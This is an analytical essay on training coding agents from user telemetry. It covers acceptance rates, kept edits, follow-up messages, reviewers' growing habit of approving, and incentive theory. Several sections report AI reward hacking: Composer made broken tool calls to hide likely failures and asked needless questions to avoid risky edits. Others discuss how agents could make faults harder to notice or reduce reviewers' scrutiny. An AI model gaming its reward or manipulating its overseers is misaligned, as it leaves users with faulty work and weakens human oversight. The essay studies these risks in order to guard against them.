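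These models may also have learned to recognise individual workers. Only 21 workers produced the 185 noun submissions, and adding each worker's identity to the model's inputs raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.33 to 0.89. In *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test in which 106 workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. Their best model used the order in which people clicked, scrolled and typed. For workers who were not in its training data, it correctly predicted whether a judgement was right 68.8% of the time. Assuming that every judgement was right would have scored 65.6%, and a decision tree modelled on the 2011 method scored 60.4%.

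A gain of three points is small, but weak predictions can still be useful across many judgements. Goyal and colleagues used theirs to give less weight to judgements that looked careless. At the best setting, this raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 64.9% with a simple majority vote to 72.0%. Used this way, the log affects only how much each explicit judgement counts.

Studies of writing and programming examine typing more closely. *IRIS* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring a document's history, uses fixed rules to divide keystrokes into stages. A long pause before a burst of text counts as planning, fast typing with few pauses as putting ideas into words, and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing. *Understanding Revision Behavior in Adaptive Writing Support Systems for Education* (2023) cites research linking writing time and keystroke counts to text quality.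 For programmers, *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) cites work connecting breaks in typing with students' results. These links concern whole essays and courses, so they are weak evidence of what an engineer's eight-second pause means for one patch.

A single typing pause has too many possible causes to interpret reliably. *TypeShift* (2021) notes that it can come from searching for a word or concentrating harder on the task. In *Keystroke dynamics as signal for shallow syntactic parsing* (2016), people paused for less time before words like "the" than before words that carry more content. So if the engineer stops before typing "authentication" in a follow-up request, the cause may be the word rather than the agent's work.

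People also differ in how steady their typing is. *Keystroke Dynamics as Part of Lifelogging* (Smeaton, Krishnamurthy and Suryanarayana, 2020) reports on the typing of four people over more than six months. Some typed with almost the same rhythm every day while others varied a lot, and the study found no significant link between their typing and how well they had slept the night before. A team hoping to detect tired reviewers from their typing would need to show that the method works for those particular reviewers.

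### Facial reactions

A webcam that tracks the eyes can also record the face. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained points for picking up passengers and lost points for hitting roadblocks or parked cars. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers trained a neural network to infer from the viewers' facial movements and nods which kind of event had just happened.

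The model ranked the three events better than chance on recordings it had not seen. In live sessions with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to infer its goal, and in nine sessions it did better than a taxi that moved at random. Beating random movement is a low bar, but the result shows that faces carry some usable information. People may be little better at reading faces. When six of the researchers tried to rank the events from the recordings, only one did significantly better than chance.

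The system could not tell what a reaction was about. The viewers sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch, but an engineer might frown at a colleague's message while the agent's patch is on the screen. People also smile from frustration as well as pleasure, and a reaction can come before or after the event that causes it.

### Checking a signal before using it

A team can test any of these signals by collecting explicit labels for a small random sample of work. Rzeszotarski and Kittur found that labels for 20% of their submissions, or 23 to 37 tasks, were enough for predictions on the rest to correlate with the true scores. The test should use people whose data was not used in training, and compare the signal with a trivial rule such as "always approve" or "prefer the longer answer". The team should repeat the test after the model changes, because a signal that matched people's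 judgements of the old model may not match their judgements of the new one.

| Signal | What it can indicate | Main confounds | Cheapest check against explicit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Interest, confusion or careful reading | Length, task, reader, absence | Ask whether a few outputs were useful and whether they were hard to follow; compare within each person and task |
| Clicks on a list | Preference among the options seen | Position, trust, quality of the alternatives | Shuffle the order and have someone else rank a sample |
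| Mouse and scrolling | How far someone read; which of two answers they prefer | Length, layout, device | Ask for a choice on some pairs and compare with a rule based on length |
| Gaze | Which text someone looked at | Webcam error, layout, looking without reading | Use the same pairs and see whether gaze improves on mouse data |
| Typing pauses and deletions | Planning, effort or revision | Choice of words, typing habits, pasting | Ask what caused a few of the long pauses |
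| Activity over a whole task | Effort or carelessness | Personal style, task design | Have an expert mark a sample of finished work, then test on new people |
| Facial reactions | Pleasure or annoyance at an event | Distraction, ambiguous smiles, delay | Ask for a good-or-bad rating straight after a few events |

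## Reading acceptance rates, later edits and follow-up messages

When the engineer accepts a patch, rewrites part of it the next day or sends a message complaining about it, they are responding to the agent's work, so records of these actions are easier to interpret than records of a pause or a glance. Companies that make coding tools already train on these actions. But each one reflects only what the engineer had noticed when they took it.

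### How Cursor prices a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns the responses into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

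0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make a suggestion only above that level. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40% would use 0.6 and −0.4 instead. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The model learns from the rewards alone, so it doesn't need to be given p. The training is on-policy, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

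The resulting model, which Cursor announced in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total. The table shows the effect on the simplified reward if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 30% of them (an invented figure).

| | Old model | New model |
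|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total reward | 50 | 106 |

The reward doubles while the number of accepted suggestions hardly changes. Programmers still benefit from seeing 213 fewer suggestions they don't want. The accepted suggestions may also have become longer or better, but the acceptance rate can't show that.

GitHub reports a similar pattern for Copilot's next edit suggestions. Its May 2025 release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions with a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, so the number accepted was unchanged. The November release showed 24.5% fewer with a 26.5% higher rate, so developers accepted about 4.5% fewer. GitHub had made the model suggest edits less often partly because developers complained about getting too many, so this may well have been a good trade.

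A developer can also raise the acceptance rate by making suggestions trivial. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that people accept and keep. But longer suggestions can be padded. An early version trained with reinforcement learning added unnecessary comments to its completions, and GitHub had to penalise them.

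### Whether accepted code is correct

Whether a suggestion is accepted depends on the developer as well as the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), a study with an industrial partner, found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with a history of accepting more. Suppose a careful engineer would accept a suggestion 20% of the time and a hasty engineer 40%. Under Cursor's simplified rule, a model that could distinguish the two would show the suggestion only to the hasty engineer. According to Jackson and colleagues, an early Copilot filter had 11 inputs, one of which was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

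*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people accept more from the assistants that help them most. In the study, 243 people, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve short coding problems with autocomplete, a chatbot or no assistant. Chatbot users with the larger of two CodeLlama models finished tasks about 23% faster than those with the smaller one, but they copied code from 27% of its messages, compared with 29% for the smaller model. Autocomplete users accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller model's. Neither difference in acceptance was statistically significant, so the study suggests that acceptance rates can miss a real difference in usefulness, but not that people accept more from less useful models.

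The participants' comments suggest why. Many said that the larger model's autocomplete suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five. People were also 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested as one that appeared unprompted, so changing the interface alone could shift the acceptance rate. Today's agents are far more capable than these models, so the exact numbers probably won't apply to them.

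The survival of accepted code was a better guide to time saved than the acceptance rate. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still unaltered in the file after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from the larger CodeLlama model survived more often than code from the smaller one, which is consistent with the time people saved using each model.

This is partly because programmers often accept code in order to look at it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) divided programmers' sessions with GitHub Copilot into states such as debugging and writing new code. Programmers accepted 98% of suggestions when they were putting off thinking about them until later, but only 12% when they were thinking about what new code to write. A developer who rewards a model for accepted suggestions is therefore often rewarding it for code that nobody has checked yet.

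Some people accept AI-generated code without checking it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and only 25% said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one said they had accepted code that later proved to have a subtle bug. That alone doesn't show that such bugs are common, since one mistake in years of work would count. But people who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported subtle bugs more often, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.66. These results rely on people's recollections, so they leave out bugs the respondents never found.

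### Composer and the edits that last

Cursor's coding agent takes on whole tasks, so the company looks at what happens afterwards. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures. The first, Keep Rate, is the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. The second uses a language model to read the user's next message and judge whether the user was satisfied. Cursor treats moving on to another feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and pasting in an error report as a reliable sign that it didn't.

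By March 2026 Cursor was also using such responses to train Composer, the model behind the agent. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor runs automatic tests to check that nothing has become worse before it releases the next version. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users' responses is worthwhile because a user is much harder to simulate than a computer.

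In an A/B test of a new version of a coding agent, the share of agent edits that persisted rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, so some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may be due to shorter waits rather than better code.

A persistent edit is better evidence of a good suggestion than a Tab press, because the user has had time to find problems. But an edit also persists when nobody has noticed its fault or reopened the file. Composer gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a subtle bug can take weeks to show up. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, since the user will judge a complete result. The user will also have more code to check at once, which could make faults easier to miss.

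### Two ways Composer beat its reward

Composer acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1. Six successes and four failures give an average reward of 0.2. If the model makes broken tool calls on the four hard tasks, those tasks disappear from the data and the average becomes 1, although four users still didn't get what they asked for. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

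In the other reward hack, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, which made the behaviour harder to recognise as a problem. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function so that the editing rate stabilised.

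Cursor Tab has a similar incentive by design, because showing no suggestion gets a reward of 0 and a bad suggestion gets a negative reward. This is harmless for autocomplete, since a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. But a user who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a question instead has to spend time answering it. The reward a developer sets for doing nothing should therefore depend on whether the user was waiting for something.

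Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

This is partly right, but users can object only to what they notice. An unnecessary question is easy to see, yet Cursor says it caught the problem by monitoring the model's behaviour and does not say that users reported it. A flaw hidden in a patch is much harder to see, and a reviewer may keep a patch because they checked it less carefully. Neither of Composer's hacks relied on making users less careful, so they provide little evidence about whether user complaints would expose a model that did.

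Automatic tests can catch some failures that users miss, but models can exploit the tests too. Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In some of these tasks, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, and tests determined the reward. Cursor reports that training at this scale led to unexpected reward hacking.

### When the user does nothing

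Silence is a poor sign of rejection, as the example of uncopied answers showed, but RLinf's ten-second rule for code suggestions treats it as one. RLinf's published experiment doesn't show how much harm this does, because a language model graded the suggestions in place of real users.

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, in their March 2026 paper on learning from copied answers, treats each silence as uncertain. Let u be the chance that the user liked the answer and v the chance that they were inclined to copy answers they liked. If they did not copy it, the chance that they liked it anyway is

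u(1 − v) / (1 − uv)

Suppose a user has a 70% chance of liking each of two answers, one factual and one casual. Users copy 90% of the factual answers they like, 20% of the casual answers they like, and none of the answers they dislike. If the user copies neither answer, the chance that they liked it drops to 19% for the factual answer and 65% for the casual one.

The method trains one model to estimate u and another to estimate v. It counts the uncopied casual answer as 65% liked and 35% disliked, updates both models and repeats the process. The model that estimates u then serves as the reward model.

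In tests on three datasets, this worked much better than treating every uncopied answer as a dislike. On one dataset, the reward model explained 52% of the variation in users' true preferences, up from 15%, and on another it explained 79%, up from 55%. The advantage was greatest when few people acted on their opinions, as is usual in live logs. The researchers could check the results against the true preferences because they had simulated the copying.

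A company with only a log can't make that check. The paper proves that the method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are correct, but the copy rate gives only the product of u and v. People copy 14% of answers whether u is 0.7 and v is 0.2 or u is 0.2 and v is 0.7. In the first case, there is a 65% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer, and in the second, a 7% chance. The company would need other evidence to tell the two cases apart, such as explicit ratings for a random sample of answers.

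The method also assumes that a copy always means approval. That may be reasonable for copied text, apart from the occasional misclick, but it is a poor fit for approvals of an agent's work. An engineer who approves without reading has formed no opinion, which the equation doesn't allow for. The correction would adjust for the engineer's silences but still treat every reflexive approval as certain praise.

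### Learning from what users write next

In a follow-up message, users can explain what was wrong with a response as well as signal that something was wrong. Liu and colleagues studied such messages in two large public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS came from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat came from people using a free chatbot for everyday tasks. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Users rephrased their request, pointed out a mistake, supplied a correction or asked for more detail.

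Finding this feedback automatically was difficult. In the hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model would probably do better, and a pasted error report is easier to classify than a vague complaint, but no model can detect dissatisfaction that the user never expressed.

A developer who rewarded praise would be teaching the model to comply with inappropriate or harmful requests. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised the model for going along with something inappropriate. In the LMSYS data, some users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

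The researchers then trained two small models in several ways. The simplest made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the others, GPT-4o mini wrote new answers for the small models to imitate, sometimes after seeing the user's complaint about the original answer. The table gives the results for one of them, Vicuna-7B, using conversations from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of short questions written for the benchmark, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users.

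| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praised answers up, criticised answers down | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to randomly chosen requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, but written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best score on short questions and the worst on complex ones. The other small model, Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern more strongly, and its WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8 when GPT-4o mini was given the complaints. With conversations from LMSYS, Mistral-7B did not improve on the short questions either.

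Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often reveal something the user had not said at first. A model trained on the improved answers learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it worse at following requests that are already clear. This explanation fits another of their tests, in which a scoring model compared new answers written using the complaint with new answers written without it. Given only the original request, the scoring model preferred the complaint-based answer 19% of the time. Given the complaint as well, it preferred that answer 48% of the time, which is still no better than even.

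For a coding agent, this suggests using a complaint to fix the task at hand but being more cautious about training on it. If the engineer writes "no, use the other library", the next attempt should use that library, but one message isn't enough to show that the agent should prefer it for everyone.

### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. By August the company's figure was 97%. The two figures may cover different users, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean people became less careful.

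Better evidence on habit comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell over time. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same codebases fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

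Approval rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed and hardly at all with the date, so a general improvement in the agents is a less likely explanation, though the study did not measure code quality. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. Comments may have dropped because reviewers found less to object to, even if they were still paying full attention.

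The same study shows that elapsed time can mislead. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the requests were mostly waiting in a queue, but a developer might take the increase for more thorough checking.

Every command planted in Anthropic's experiment was dangerous, so its quality never justified approving it, yet testers blocked fewer of them as sessions went on. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that repeated approval reduces scrutiny, although the experiment covers only single sessions of paid testing and the review study can't separate habit from justified trust.

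Many users stop answering prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, the share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically roughly doubles with experience, to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them have probably moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. If so, a low rejection rate understates how much they supervise.

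Uninformative prompts are part of the problem, because a person can read one carefully and still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt might ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can do anything the script contains. The study looked only at cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't measure how risky automatic approval is in general.

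Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a separate AI model decides whether each potentially risky action can go ahead. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

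Auto mode also changes what the approval log means. In August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The automated check handles routine requests, and the user sees a request mainly when the agent can't find a safer way forward, for instance after three blocked actions in a row. The requests that still reach a person are therefore more doubtful than before, so the human approval rate could fall even if users were no more careful. If a developer trained on automated and human approvals together, the agent would largely learn to do what another model approves.

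## Working out whether reward can be raised by changing the supervisor

Suppose that 70% of an agent's patches are correct, and that reviewers accept 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the faulty ones. The acceptance rate is then 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%. If a developer uses acceptance as the reward, training could raise the rate to 80% by increasing the share of correct patches to 80%, or by leaving that share at 70% and making faults harder to notice, so that reviewers accept 45% of the faulty patches.

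| | Before training | More correct patches | Less noticeable faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Faulty patches that reviewers accept | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| Acceptance rate (the reward) | 72.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted faulty patches, as a share of all patches | 6% | 4% | 13.5% |

The approval log looks the same in both cases, but the share of patches that pass review with a fault falls by a third in one and more than doubles in the other.

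To see what training has to gain, let c be the share of correct patches, g the chance that reviewers accept a correct one and f the chance that they accept a faulty one:

acceptance = c × g + (1 − c) × f

Each extra percentage point of c adds g − f = 0.75 points to the acceptance rate, and each extra point of f adds 1 − c = 0.30 points. Raising c therefore has the larger effect here, though training will also depend on which change is easier to make. On hard tasks, where perhaps 30% of patches are correct, a point of f adds 0.70, almost as much as a point of c. Less scrutiny also reduces the reward for doing better work. Once f has reached 45%, a point of c adds only 0.50, because reviewers would have accepted nearly half of the faulty patches anyway.

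### When influence becomes an incentive

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this kind of problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. For an agent that learns from telemetry, two paths matter:

- output → recorded behaviour → reward
- output → supervisor's state → recorded behaviour → reward

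The supervisor's state here means the engineer's attention and trust when reviewing a patch, not their opinion of that patch. The developer wants training to work through the shorter path, where a better patch wins approval because it is better, but the longer path, through the supervisor's state, also leads to reward.

Everitt and colleagues call influencing something an instrumental goal (a means to reward) if the agent can change it and the change raises the reward. If a diagram of the design has no path from the agent's output through the engineer's trust to the reward, the agent can't have an incentive to influence that trust. A path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, since the engineer might be equally careful whatever the agent writes.

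The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent initially gets reward for rocks by mistake. Passing the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain squares switches the reward for either object between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximises its reward sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

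Flipping those squares is tampering with the reward function. A coding agent would do the same if it edited the script that turns logs into scores. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from tampering with the function's inputs, where the scoring rule stays the same but receives false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its own camera. A coding agent would do something similar if it triggered the "accept" event itself.

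Some researchers count feedback tampering as a form of tampering with the reward function, because people's feedback trains or updates that function. With telemetry, the line between tampering with the function and tampering with its input is less clear, since the engineer both judges the patch and produces the data that the developer scores. A misleading summary of one patch tampers with the input, because it changes what the engineer sees. A lasting habit of skimming is closer to tampering with the function, because it changes how the engineer scores every later patch. A developer can protect scripts and logs with ordinary access controls but has no equivalent way to protect the engineer's attention.

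### Four routes to a higher reward

The least demanding route is selection, which needs no planning and no understanding of the engineer. Suppose an agent writes plain summaries for half its patches and confident summaries for the other half, and engineers accept 70% of the first group and 75% of the second, although the code is equally good. If the developer trains the agent to imitate the accepted patches and their summaries, the share of confident summaries rises from 50% to about 52% after one round, 67% after ten and 89% after thirty. At one round every five hours, which Cursor can manage, thirty rounds take about six days.

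A trait can spread in this way even if supervisors dislike it, provided it tends to come with something they like. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a small language model so that requests containing the words "can you" tended to get either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reinforcement learning on those rankings raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%, even though GPT-4.1 chose the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when given pairs with similar content. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good, the word did not spread.

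They deliberately linked quality to the word "AI", and whether such links arise in ordinary training is an open question. Confident summaries can win approvals directly, though, which the word "AI" could not. There is also at least one case from a real product. Meta found that models trained to predict a thumbs-up favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions, which is one of the reasons *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives for not using those models directly as the reward in live reinforcement learning.

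An agent can influence the engineer within a single task when it takes several actions before the engineer decides. An agent that works for an hour may send progress notes, ask questions and explain its choices, and any of these can affect how carefully the engineer reads the final patch. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits early steps with rewards that arrive later, so the kind of note that tends to come before approvals becomes more common, even if the agent didn't write it to win approval.

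Influencing the supervisor across tasks takes longer. If an engineer learns from Monday's patches that checking is a waste of time, they will review Friday's patches less carefully. Training encourages this only if it credits Monday's outputs with reward from Friday's approvals.

An agent can also raise its reward misleadingly without changing the supervisor, by exploiting gaps in the logging. Composer did this when it made broken tool calls that removed likely failures from its training data. The developer can fix this by repairing the log, but that wouldn't make a careless reviewer more careful.

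| Route | What the model must do | What the training must do | After one pass over old logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of persuasive outputs | Vary its outputs | Make accepted outputs more likely | Remains, because persuasive outputs have already won approvals |
| Influence within a task | Act several times before the supervisor decides | Credit early steps with the final approval | The model can learn what worked before but can't try anything new |
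| Influence across tasks | Work with the same people repeatedly | Credit earlier outputs with later approvals, or compare versions over a long period | Mostly removed |
| Gaps in the logging | Behave in ways the log misses or misreads | Drop those cases or score them too generously | The model can't look for new gaps, but old ones still distort the data |

Training once on old logs helps prevent a model from raising its reward by changing its supervisors. Their reactions are already recorded, so the new model can't try a different kind of reassurance and see whether approvals rise. But those supervisors were reading an earlier model's outputs, and if they approved confident summaries more often, the data already favors such summaries.

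Hahm and colleagues tested something close to this. They took two other models in which answers mentioning "AI" were no better than the rest, and trained them with reward models built from the skewed comparisons. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The effects were much smaller than in the original model, but neither model had produced any of the data. In another test, the researchers mixed skewed comparisons into an ordinary dataset, and 5% of them were enough to make the word more common among the highest-scoring answers.

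The protection also lasts for only one round of training. If the developer releases the new model, collects reactions to it and trains on them, the agent is again learning from people it has influenced, though more slowly.

### Whether short-horizon training is enough

A developer might argue that influence across tasks is only a theoretical worry, because most training scores each patch on its own approval. This argument has some merit. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method based on the same idea, in which the agent learns only from the reward for its next action. That reward can include approval for actions that look likely to help later, so the agent can learn to act with foresight without getting credit for what its actions cause. This should limit slow, multi-step influence, but it might not stop the agent from writing a single persuasive summary, because the approval for that summary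 arrives immediately.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) finds that a shorter horizon (the number of steps of reward that training takes into account) rules out slow forms of influence and leaves less time for influence to make up for the reward given up to achieve it. But a shorter horizon also hides the long-term harms of influence. For example, clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the site less afterwards, so it is the best choice over one step even though it is a bad choice over a longer horizon. Similarly, if engineers see through overconfident summaries after a week, training will count the damage only if its horizon covers the whole week.

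It is also surprisingly hard to make training short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the reward in the next round:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

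A learner that cares only about the current round should always defect, because defecting earns 0.5 more whatever happened before. Simple learners trained this way did defect. A further experiment added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate often scored better, so they were kept and copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each copy was still learning only from its current reward.

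An A/B test could have the same effect on a coding agent. Suppose a developer tries two versions for a month, and one of them gradually leads engineers to check less. That version will end the month with the higher acceptance rate, and the developer will probably keep it. The test therefore selects for behavior based on its effects over a month, even if each training update used only one patch.

Krueger and colleagues found another leak that needs no such selection. They used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, and set it to ignore future rewards completely. In three of five runs, the learner still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. This was probably because it tended to repeat its previous action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating (worth 0) and defected after defecting (worth −0.5), which made cooperation look better than it was. The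 same could happen with telemetry. Engineers who use a reassuring agent have usually seen its earlier reassurances by the time they judge its next patch, so training on the log credits that patch with trust that earlier patches built.

### An incentive is not a behaviour

None of this shows that a particular model will influence its supervisors. Krueger and colleagues separate three claims about incentives. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the model's score. It is revealed if the model would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. The model pursues the incentive only if it behaves that way. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams concern the first claim.

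The distinction is a good reason to test models instead of rejecting them on the basis of a diagram alone. It offers less reassurance about their safety, because an incentive can stay hidden until the developer makes a change that seems harmless. In the game, population-based training changed the learners' behaviour even though the reward stayed the same.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. They built this effect into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real readers' interests change. They tested whether population-based training increased this drift. With it, the recommender became accurate sooner and moved users' interests further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training went with more drift only above about 60% accuracy, and with less drift below that. A developer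 who finds no sign of influence in a weak model has therefore learned little about a stronger one. Researchers have since trained language models that learn to influence the people rating them.

One attempt to remove the incentive moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the game but not in the recommender. For coding agents, the equivalent would be to rotate versions among engineers.

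A system can also influence people without having an incentive to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the recommender simulation and found that a system choosing topics at random still caused some drift. Likewise, an agent trained without telemetry could make engineers careless by being right so often that they stop checking its work.

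### Learning the goal while pursuing it

With on-policy training, the agent affects its supervisors while the developer is using their behaviour to infer what the agent should do. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies what can go wrong in such arrangements. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

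"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with, and uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts the agent can't change. Suppose a child learns its goal by asking one of its parents. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one just reveals the answer, but if they might disagree, the child can influence the goal by choosing whom to ask. A coding agent that can choose between a strict reviewer and a lenient one can influence its goal in the same way.

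Armstrong and colleagues simulated the example on a small grid, where each step costs 0.1, and compared an ordinary learner with one that treats the mother's answer as a fixed fact. The ordinary learner went wrong in several ways:

- When the mother was certain to say "banker", it walked over to ask her anyway, because only hearing the answer would fix its goal. It scored 9.5, and the other learner, which went straight to the money, scored 9.9.
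- When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided asking. Until it asked, its goal counted as half banker and half doctor, so it could go for the money and credit itself with 4.9. Judged by the goal it would have been given, it scored −0.1, when 0.9 was available.

They also show that such an agent can accept a guaranteed loss to get an easier goal. If asking the mother lost the child 1 point whichever career was right, the child would still ask her, because it would finish with 9 points instead of the 1 it would get by asking the father.

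The second failure is the most relevant to coding agents. If engineers reject more patches after saying they want full test coverage, an agent rewarded for approval gets more reward by not asking whether they want it.

Checking that the average outcome hasn't changed isn't enough either. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player who will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and who is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the player can swap the rewards, so that losing is rewarded instead. The reward still has a 50% chance of favouring each colour, so by their definition the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the player will swap.

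"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" concludes that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it is almost certainly riggable. This applies to most systems that learn from live telemetry, since they are usually built to adjust in response to users.

### Taking the supervisor's changes out of the reward

If an agent has an incentive to influence its supervisor because doing so can raise its reward, one remedy is to remove that path to reward. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that judge every future outcome by their current reward function, so they gain nothing by changing the function later. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent will still avoid the user if it plans around future changes to its reward function, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. If it ignores such changes when planning, it neither seeks nor avoids them,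 so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

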